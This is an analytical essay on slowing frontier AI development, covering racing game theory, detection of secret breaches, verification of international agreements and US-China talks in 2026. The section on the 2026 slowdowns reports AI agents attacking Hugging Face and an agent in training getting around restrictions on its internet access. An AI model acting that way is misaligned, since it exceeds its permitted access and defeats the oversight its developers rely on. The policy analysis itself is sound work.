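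Khanna's liability proposal would affect pace indirectly. A developer that had to pay for the damage it caused would have a reason to slow down when its safeguards fell behind, and nobody would have to set a permitted rate. But liability works poorly for a catastrophe so large that the company couldn't pay or no court could hear the case.

### Who should decide

The political scientist David Karpf thinks company leaders should not set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them if they get in the company's way. In Karpf's view, Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage over competitors that don't.

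Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors, who have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose large fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation have neither advantage, and they may hope for a much better paid job there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

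The November essay answers part of Karpf's September criticism. Amodei now wants evaluators and limits to be legal requirements, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict Anthropic far more than its own 14 days. But a leading company can still gain from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its challengers more. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, wrote on his blog that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", The Indian Express reports.

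Whether leading companies would gain depends partly on whether the law sets a single limit or measures each company against its own past pace. A fixed cost for audits is hardest on small companies, which is a reason to apply such duties only above a certain size. The Frontier Act's use of revenue and resources might allow this.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but he says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says that states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections and promises to make legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and asking whether the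 company supports it, Common Dreams reports.

Amodei defends company leadership by appealing to a "Race to the Top", in which companies adopt a rival's good practices to attract staff and customers. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators within a day is some evidence for this. But staff and customers may reward a company for letting evaluators in and still prefer the company with the best model. A company that slows down risks losing that lead, so market pressure is less likely to spread a slowdown than evaluator access.

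The best argument for giving companies some role is that they know more than officials do. In his June policy essay, Amodei acknowledged that regulators often lack the information they need, and that a technology's effects may be hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, a government agency, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects, would test models for specified risks. The government could block a model based on the results, with safeguards against political favoritism.

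Part of this ignorance comes from the companies' secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. A law could give an agency access to the evidence that companies withhold and pay for staff who can interpret it. The rest of the problem is scientific. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would keep taking the same risks "with a stamp of approval".

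The Institute for Progress wants the government to build the means of slowing automated research before it has to choose a rate. This order is sensible because officials will be better able to choose a limit if they have already measured the pace for a year than if they start during an emergency.

Companies could then supply the records, independent evaluators could estimate the pace, and a public agency could set the limit within bounds written by Congress. The agency would have to publish its reasons and apply the same measure to every developer, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. These checks would slow the agency down, but they would guard against the favoritism that Chan and colleagues warn of.

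## When one actor can move ahead of the others

A national agency can hold all developers in its own country to the same limit, but not developers abroad. Until a law exists, a company that slows down also gives its domestic rivals a chance to pass it. The risk depends on its lead, meaning how many months its best model is ahead of a rival's. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the top American companies, and that they seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average gap of about seven months between American and Chinese public releases. It adds two months because American companies often keep their best models internal, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

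### Who gains from which limit

Suppose the leader scores 160 on a capability index, a close follower is three months behind, and a distant follower is nine months behind. All three gain 30 points a year, so the followers score 152.5 and 137.5.

| Limit | Close follower's gap | Distant follower's gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 9 months |
| 15 points a year for everyone | 6 months | 18 months |
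| 15 points a year for the leader only | Closes after 6 months | Closes after 18 months |
| Ceiling of 170 for everyone | Closes after 7 months | Closes after 13 months |

The leader does best under an equal cap on the rate, which leaves the gaps between actors unchanged in points but doubles them when measured in time. The close follower would rather slow only the leader. A distant follower loses little by accepting a ceiling, because it would not reach the ceiling for 13 months, whereas an equal cap on the rate would prolong its disadvantage. All three could sincerely favor slowing down and still reject one another's proposals.

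Anthropic wrote in May that it hoped democracies would "secure a commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a neck-and-neck race with China. An equal cap on the rate fits that hope much better than a ceiling. In his November essay, Amodei acknowledges a tension in being ahead, because a leading company can pull others more strongly toward safer practices but also accelerates the field.

A developer that observes a 90-day waiting period alone could quickly lose its lead. In the earlier example of accelerating research, a developer that observed the wait finished its first four models on days 120, 225, 285 and 330. A rival that starts 90 days later and never waits finishes its own on days 210, 270, 300 and 315. The leader is 90 days ahead with the first model, 45 with the second and 15 with the third, but the rival finishes the fourth 15 days earlier. If the leader stopped all work on the next generation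 during each wait, both would finish their second models on the same day.

A rival that started 270 days behind would not finish its fourth model until day 495. In this example, a company that waits alone would risk its lead over domestic competitors long before it risked the lead over China. A law binding all American developers would remove the more immediate threat.

A follower's speed also depends partly on the leader's. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, and ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies held new models back for another six months, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. The ChinaTalk author thinks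 limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

That conclusion depends on uncertain estimates of how much copying helps, and it is weaker if American companies stop the copying by other means. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. If that holds, Chinese developers have already lost most of this help, and a slowdown would remove little more.

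TheZvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says. Lifland thinks the lead matters less, because he considers many years of slowdown necessary and none of these estimates comes close to that.

### When racing pays and when restraint does

Game theory can show why developers who all dislike a race may still take part in one. Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or slow down. If either races, there is a risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If there is no disaster, each gets 50 when they make the same choice. When only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20.

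With a 10% risk, the expected payoffs to A and then B are:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| **A races** | 72, 18 | 45, 45 |

A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 45. Each would get 50 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down can't solve it alone, because each does better by breaking it.

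With a 50% risk, the payoffs become:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 10 | 25, 25 |

If B slows down, A now does better by slowing down too, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a developer that slows down alone gets only 10. A has reason to slow down only if it is more than 60% sure that B will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan.

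Once the risk passes 37.5%, a developer expects to gain less by racing alone than by mutual restraint. This threshold rises with the lone racer's share of the prize. If a lone racer got 95 and left its rival with 5, the risk would have to exceed 47%. The two developers may also disagree about the risk. If A believes it is 10%, A will race, and B will then race too, even if B believes it is 50%. Evidence that persuades only the more cautious developer therefore doesn't help much.

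In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this exchange as a sign that the companies want to slow down only if they all do. However, a developer that privately expected to gain from racing alone could say the same thing without giving anything up.

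*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a payoff matrix for racing as its advocates see it, a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that these advocates overestimate the prize and overlook that one country's racing makes others more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

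Real developers can change speed as they watch one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that do so. Safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the better of the two models is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. What the firms do depends on the hazard, roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time during a race:

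- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one example the hazard is 0.9, so either outcome is possible. A leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes the race earns about 1.5% less than one that races throughout. This small loss is enough to keep a leader racing if it expects no restraint in return.

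When the hazard is above 1, the leader gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never does. Only the most advanced model creates danger in this theory, so the leader can make both firms safer for a while by slowing alone. In the payoff tables above, by contrast, a firm never gains by slowing alone, because one firm racing is as dangerous as two. A company that is clearly ahead therefore has a better reason to slow down alone than one that is tied with a rival.

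### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model of how competition affects the care developers take. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

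Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds a disaster risk of *ε*/*n*, since the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that value is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A larger *μ*, meaning that skill matters more than cutting corners, makes it safer.

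When every team knows every capability, the best team wins but takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Weight of capability *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
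|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. If teams do know about themselves, sharing that knowledge usually adds to the danger when enmity is high, but it can help when enmity is low and skill counts for little, as the last row shows.

This result counts against having companies publish the scores of unreleased models, because the scores might reveal that the race is close. But the result concerns knowledge of rivals' abilities, whereas a pacing agreement depends on knowing whether rivals are keeping to the limit. An evaluator could confirm that without publishing any scores. The result also assumes that teams choose their safety level only once, so none can respond to another's restraint.

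Later models include how the race unfolds over time. *To regulate or not* (2019) compares a race that is nearly over with one that has far to go. Its developers must complete a number of steps to reach the goal, and careless developers move faster. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms decide when to stop permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither takes the technology beyond a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, both may race forever, because a firm that stops first falls behind before its rival notices and stops too.

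Observation therefore helps companies to show restraint as well as to catch cheats. But faster detection can backfire when companies have only moderate trust in each other's rationality. Each may be tempted to wait until the other has stopped, when both would otherwise have stopped immediately. If detection becomes faster still, stopping early becomes stable again.

### What a secret breach gains

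An agreement also has to withstand secret cheating. Let *d* be the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery by the other parties. In that time an honest developer makes *d* months of progress at the agreed pace. A developer moving at *a* times that pace makes *a* × *d* months of progress, so it gains

*a* × *d* − *d* = (*a* − 1) × *d*.

| Cheat's pace | Gain with a three-month lag | Longest lag that keeps the gain to one month |
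|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3 months | 30 days |
| 4x | 9 months | 10 days |
| 8x | 21 months | About 4 days |

An actor that works at twice the agreed pace and is detected after three months gains roughly the lead that one American company usually has over another. At four times the agreed pace, it gains about as much as the American lead over China. If the agreed pace stays the same while AI makes faster research possible, the temptation to exceed it grows every year, and detection has to get faster to keep up.

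The formula assumes the cheat's pace is constant. If the pace rises steadily from 2x to 4x over the three months, it averages 3x and the gain is six months. The lag should also include the time the others need to agree on a response. METR's study of Anthropic took about 12 weeks from the team's arrival to publication, even with Anthropic cooperating. An inquiry that slow would let a cheat at 2x gain nearly three months.

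Fudenberg and Koh reach the same result in other units. A firm that races secretly builds a lead before its rival detects it, and keeps that lead even if the rival then starts racing. At middling levels of risk, pacing is therefore stable only if the detection lag is no longer than some maximum. With the values used above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety, their formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 time units when the hazard is 0.9 and 0.09 when it is 0.6. The time units are arbitrary, but whatever the unit, firms that think the danger is a third lower need to detect breaches about seven times as fast.

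One suggestion is that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag, since they can see a model before its release. This works only if the evaluators are allowed to tell the other parties promptly what they find, and permission to publish a report months later does not cover that.

### Making restraint safer for each side

A company can make a conditional commitment to slow down if its rivals do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's June proposal required several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Such a commitment suits a case like the one with a 50% risk, where each side wants to slow down but fears doing so alone. It is much less useful with a 10% risk, because each side would still want to break the agreement once the other had slowed down.

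Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, calls the June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." One holdout could indeed keep the pledge from taking effect, and that risk grows with the number of companies that have to agree. If each of four rivals had an independent 90% chance of joining, all four would join only 66% of the time, but at least three would join 95% of the time. A commitment that needed only three would take effect more often, but it would leave one company free to race. The parties could also name a common starting date and have an evaluator confirm that everyone was ready, so that nobody had to go first.

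A limit could apply only to developers near the frontier. Distant followers would have less reason to object to a limit that doesn't yet apply to them. This resembles the pattern that Fudenberg and Koh find stable, in which the follower races until it catches up while the leader eventually slows or pauses. Such a limit protects against danger from the most advanced models, but the leader would have to give up its advantage.

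A buffer could preserve part of that advantage. Suppose the limit of 15 points a year applies to the leader and to anyone within 5 points of it. In the earlier example, the close follower would reach the buffer after two months and then have to slow down. It would remain 5 points behind, which is four months at the new pace. The distant follower could advance at full speed for 14 months before the limit applied. But if many abilities are already dangerous well below the frontier, this rule leaves some developers of dangerous systems unrestricted.

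**Sharing safety results.** Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the lower boundary in the earlier example falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper one from 1 to 0.5. At a constant hazard of 0.4, where only racing was stable before, both pacing and racing are now stable, so the firms would still need to trust each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries could also reduce enmity. The companies would have to choose carefully what to share, because some safety methods also help to train more capable models.

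A company will hesitate to sign an agreement that stops it from responding when an outsider is about to overtake it. Suppose the members' scores rise by 15 points a year, and an exit clause lets them leave once an outsider gaining 30 points a year is within 5 points of them. An outsider that starts 22.5 points behind triggers the clause after 14 months. If the members need three months to confirm its score, it is only 1.25 points behind when they act, and they still need time to train a better model. The trigger therefore has to allow for delays in both measurement and training.

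A trigger that is too sensitive could end the agreement by mistake. In Fudenberg and Koh's simplest enforcement scheme, both firms race forever after any departure from the agreed pace. That threat deters cheating when the evidence is accurate, but estimates of pace can be badly wrong. Members could instead have the right to match an outsider's pace until the outsider slowed down, after which the original limit would return automatically.

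Anthropic's policy already lets the company end its conditional delay when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research first and then try hard to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Pausing first would show that the United States was serious, but it would use up part of the lead before anyone knew whether China would respond.

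### The slowdowns of 2026

Two leading companies slowed part of their work in 2026 without an agreement. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. 9to5Mac and Bloomberg reported new models from xAI and DeepSeek during August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted.

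OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. This time the company stopped training its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Because OpenAI was responding to faults in its own systems, these pauses are better evidence that a company will stop to fix a problem than that it will accept a lasting limit on its pace.

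Anthropic's delay was different because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, back six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "substantial" given how close the competitors are. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees following. Smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one during testing.

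Competitors kept releasing models, including four from Google since mid-October. Anthropic announced two of its own, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Delaying pretraining affects products that are still months from release, so Anthropic could slow down without having less to sell that month.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month on 26 October, in the filing for its share sale. False statements in that filing carry legal risks, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something. METR's embedded team might be able to confirm the new date if Anthropic lets it see the training schedule. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the company joined major stock indexes that day, which forced some funds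 to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether investors expect the delay to be costly.

Anthropic's earlier decision to hold Claude Mythos back from February to June gives a better idea of how much a company can lose by slowing down. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", so a company will sometimes accept a real competitive loss. But Anthropic chose when that delay began and ended, as it did with pretraining, and OpenAI chose the terms of its own pauses. No company had promised a rival that it would keep going slowly, so nobody had to detect a breach or decide how to respond to one. A long-term agreement would have to hold even when a member saw a competitor overtaking it and could not end the slowdown on its own.

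## Verification and agreement between countries

A government that limits its own companies will want to know that a rival's companies are slowing down too. The United States and China would each have to learn how many AI chips the other has, what they are used for, how capable its best unreleased models are, and how much of its research is done by AI. Nuclear inspectors check that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. The same would matter for AI, because a truthful report on every known laboratory is of little use if another laboratory is undeclared.

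A large training run leaves physical traces because it uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips need buildings, power and cooling. Even so, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Software progress is even harder to detect, because a better training method may be a few pages of code that a researcher can email or remember.

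Software gains also don't need a larger training run. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the same chips could next year train a model that would need three times as much computing power today, and in two years one that would need nine times as much. Satellite images of the building that houses the chips would not reveal these gains.

### Methods of checking

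*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to programs for whistleblowers. Many of the technical devices still have to be built or tested against a determined cheat. The main methods differ in how much they reveal and how ready they are:

| Method | What it can detect | Secrets it exposes | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
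| Chip and data-center accounting | Chips missing from a declaration | Size and location of data centers | Partly, for large sites and traceable chips |
| Records of computing use | Forbidden training runs, false reports | Model designs, customers' data | Only in early forms |
| Inspections | Hidden clusters, tampering | Building plans, nearby military work | Proven for nuclear sites, but not for AI |
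| Foreign or neutral assessors | Pace of unreleased models, AI's part in research | Research methods, possibly model weights | Only domestic evaluators so far |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Whatever the person knows | Yes, but unreliably |

Accounting for chips is the easiest place to start, because few companies make the advanced ones. Goldstein notes that TSMC of Taiwan dominates their manufacture. Inspectors could compare sales to each country with the chips in its declared data centers, then use suppliers' documents and satellite or infrared images to look for any that are missing. Small clusters would be hard to pick out, though. Ten thousand chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, draw 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centers. TSMC's sales records also wouldn't cover chips that China makes for itself.

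Even a perfect count of a country's chips would show how much AI research it could do, but not how fast its models were improving. The count might become more informative as automation advances. Anthropic expects that under full recursive self-improvement, the availability of computing power would entirely determine the pace of progress. A chip count would then measure the main constraint on a country's progress, though not how efficiently its software used the chips.

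Inspectors would need records to find out what the chips did. A company could log every computing job and send inspectors a hash of the log, so that they could detect any later changes. The inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen entries on machines they trust. If 1% of the entries were false, rerunning 300 would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Rerunning a job normally requires access to the model and the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses cryptographic methods that could avoid this. It also considers having an AI system review the secret material and reveal only its conclusion. Both governments would have to trust that AI, which would be difficult because the reason for the agreement is that they don't yet know how to make AI trustworthy.

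Inspections could find what the records omit. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plants against the designs that states submit, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests similar checks for hidden rooms in data centers. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds challenge inspections, which let one party demand access to a suspicious site. It also expects the United States and China to run their own checks, including with their intelligence services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centers away from sensitive military installations and from other data centers, so that inspectors see less by accident.

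A foreign assessor working inside a company would learn the most about the pace of self-improvement, but would also have the best opportunity to spy. Anthropic doesn't let even METR see its models' architecture, so it would be very unlikely to show more to an assessor who reports to the Chinese government. Assessors from a neutral country might be more acceptable, although either side could try to recruit them. In a more modest arrangement, each country's own evaluators would measure the pace, and foreign assessors would check their methods and a sample of their results.

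Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers them critical if countries need verification soon. The draft treaty suggests that states could pay whistleblowers, but warns that a government may see this as paying its citizens to defect. Protection would also have to include asylum for people who can't safely report at home.

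Automation makes whistleblowing a weaker way to detect secret projects. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 50 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 64%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people need to know, the chance falls to about 18%.

### Research hidden among customers' work

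Training a large model makes many chips exchange data constantly, so a monitor on the network cables could detect it. Research agents are much harder to recognize. They send requests to a model and receive code or analysis in return, just as paying customers do, often on the same chips. An inspector would have to read the requests to tell the two apart, which would expose customers' private data.

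Measuring the total amount of computing isn't enough to detect research done by AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that 1% of OpenAI's chips could run 200,000 AI researchers, so a measurement with a 2% margin of error could miss all of their work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the most promising way to monitor all use of a particular model is to keep its weights in a few monitored locations, secure even against the developer's own staff. Inspectors would then know where every request went, but would still have to decide which requests counted as research. Companies could make this easier by using separate data centers for research and for serving customers. If the data centers that serve customers had no access to training code or experimental results, inspectors could check that barrier instead of reading the requests. However, companies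 could no longer move chips between customers and research as demand changes, and their own researchers could still use the model through a fake customer account.

A rule on large training runs is much closer to being verifiable than a limit on the pace of research. The draft treaty tries to cover both, since one of its articles prohibits certain AI research. Chip accounting alone can't enforce that article, so enforcement would depend heavily on people who knew about the research.

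### A limit that took 16 years to verify

Governments have agreed on a numerical limit before they could measure compliance well. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both said they would respect the limit from 1976, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990.

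Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves. The magnitude *m* rises with the yield *Y*, in kilotons, roughly as

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

but *a* and *b* depend on the test site's geology. Published values are about 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.08. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to it would get more than 460 kilotons and accuse a country that had kept to the limit.

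American analysts corrected for the difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had likely violated the treaty, while many seismologists thought the tests were consistent with the limit. The administration also argued that a test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300. The treaty's original protocol required the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of calibration explosions, which would have helped. But they only had to do so once the treaty was ratified, and the administration didn't want to ratify it until verification improved.

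Scientists outside government found one way to make progress. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the nuclear test sites. Two years later the governments held a joint experiment, in which each side's scientists measured an explosion at the other's site. They used seismometers and a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the scientists worked out the yield from the wave's speed.

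A new protocol in June 1990 let each side measure on site the other's tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons, and inspect the sites of those above 35 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December. The joint experiment took place after relations had improved, so it doesn't show that better measurement alone can produce an agreement.

Three features of the treaty would be useful in an agreement on pace:

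- **Joint calibration.** A score on Anthropic's index and one on a Chinese developer's index may not mean the same thing, just as equal magnitudes in Nevada and Kazakhstan did not. Each government could let the other run secret test questions on one unreleased model in a sealed facility. This would help to put their scores on a common scale before either had to prove compliance.
- **Inspections below the limit.** The inspection thresholds of 35 and 50 kilotons gave each side access before a test came near 150. An agreement with a limit of 2x could similarly allow closer inspection from 1.5x.
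- **Tolerance for small mistakes.** The two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A noisy measure of pace would need a similar allowance, or members might accuse each other every few months.

The physics used to verify limits on underground nuclear tests has no equivalent for the pace of AI development. A country can't stop the waves from an explosion from crossing its borders, but a developer can keep a better algorithm or a high test score inside the company. An explosion is also a single event with one yield, while pace is a trend across several models and depends on a baseline. A joint calibration of AI models would soon be out of date because benchmarks become too easy, whereas the rock at a test site doesn't change from year to year.

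The comparison with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests also gives a reason not to wait for better statistics. METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x is proportionally much narrower than the range of 75 to 300 kilotons, but METR had help from the company it was studying, and a hostile government would see far less. The 150-kiloton limit also let both countries keep testing and building nuclear weapons, while a limit on pace would restrict the advantage each wants most.

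### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments now have a forum where they could plan a joint measurement, but so far they have given it a different purpose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on one later that week.

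*Urgent* (2026), an announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese statement beside the White House's, which has nearly the same content but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither statement mentions the pace of development.

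The channel still needs rules about when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says a likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without authorization. Both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. A developer that doubled its pace of recursive self-improvement without causing an incident would have nothing to report. But the channel could still give officials practice in exchanging sensitive facts about AI, which a pacing agreement would require.

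Bessent expected more from the November meeting in Shenzhen. He said in a speech that the countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange is the closest the dialogue comes to a joint calibration, since the two sides can hardly compare scores before they understand each other's tests.

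After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Neither government announced a shared measure of the pace of AI self-improvement or a limit on it. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

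Requiring human control may be a better starting point than limiting the rate of improvement. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* quotes Xi calling in Shenzhen for China and the United States to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Applied to research, that principle would rule out full recursive self-improvement without requiring a baseline or an index. Chinese scientists also helped propose the 2024 red line against AI improving itself without human approval. But neither government has said that the principle covers research, and they would still have to define human control.

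### Responses to the call for a slowdown

Beijing's replies to Amodei's September essay mainly addressed the measures he wanted Washington to take against China. He had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and asked the United States to keep its chip restrictions. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. In the quoted remarks, Guo did not say whether China would slow down if others did.

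State media went further. Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* calls the essay a "Cold War playbook" and objects to the idea that the United States should first widen its lead and then negotiate from that position. The commentary does accept that AI could run out of control and that this danger affects all of humanity. Three days later, Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that Chinese experts think Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. Because Global Times is state-run, these articles show how Beijing is willing to have the proposal described, but they are not a negotiating position.

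Trump has rejected a slowdown outright. The Korea Times reports that he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. In NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, he says that "whoever wins AI wins". He was less consistent in November. In Shenzhen he promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, but he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. Incident reports and rules about weapons are compatible with both statements, but a shared limit on pace would be hard to reconcile with his promise in Shenzhen.

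Each government can cite the other as a reason to continue. American officials warn that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down, and Chinese commentators present American caution as a way to hold China back. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" for his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

### Whether export controls help

Supporters of export controls want the United States to have a large enough lead to slow down without falling behind. In the earlier example, a Chinese developer is 22.5 index points behind the American leader and gains 30 points a year. If only the American leader slows, to 15 points a year, the Chinese developer catches up in 18 months. If chip controls also slow the Chinese developer to 24 points a year, catching up takes 30 months. The controls would give American companies another year for safety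 work without requiring them to trust China.

For the same reason, China has little reason to welcome an agreement that leaves the controls in place. An equal cap on the rate would prolong its developers' disadvantage, and the controls would keep them from catching up later. Critics therefore see the controls as an obstacle to agreement. They can point to November, when the United States announced new restrictions three days before Trump met Xi.

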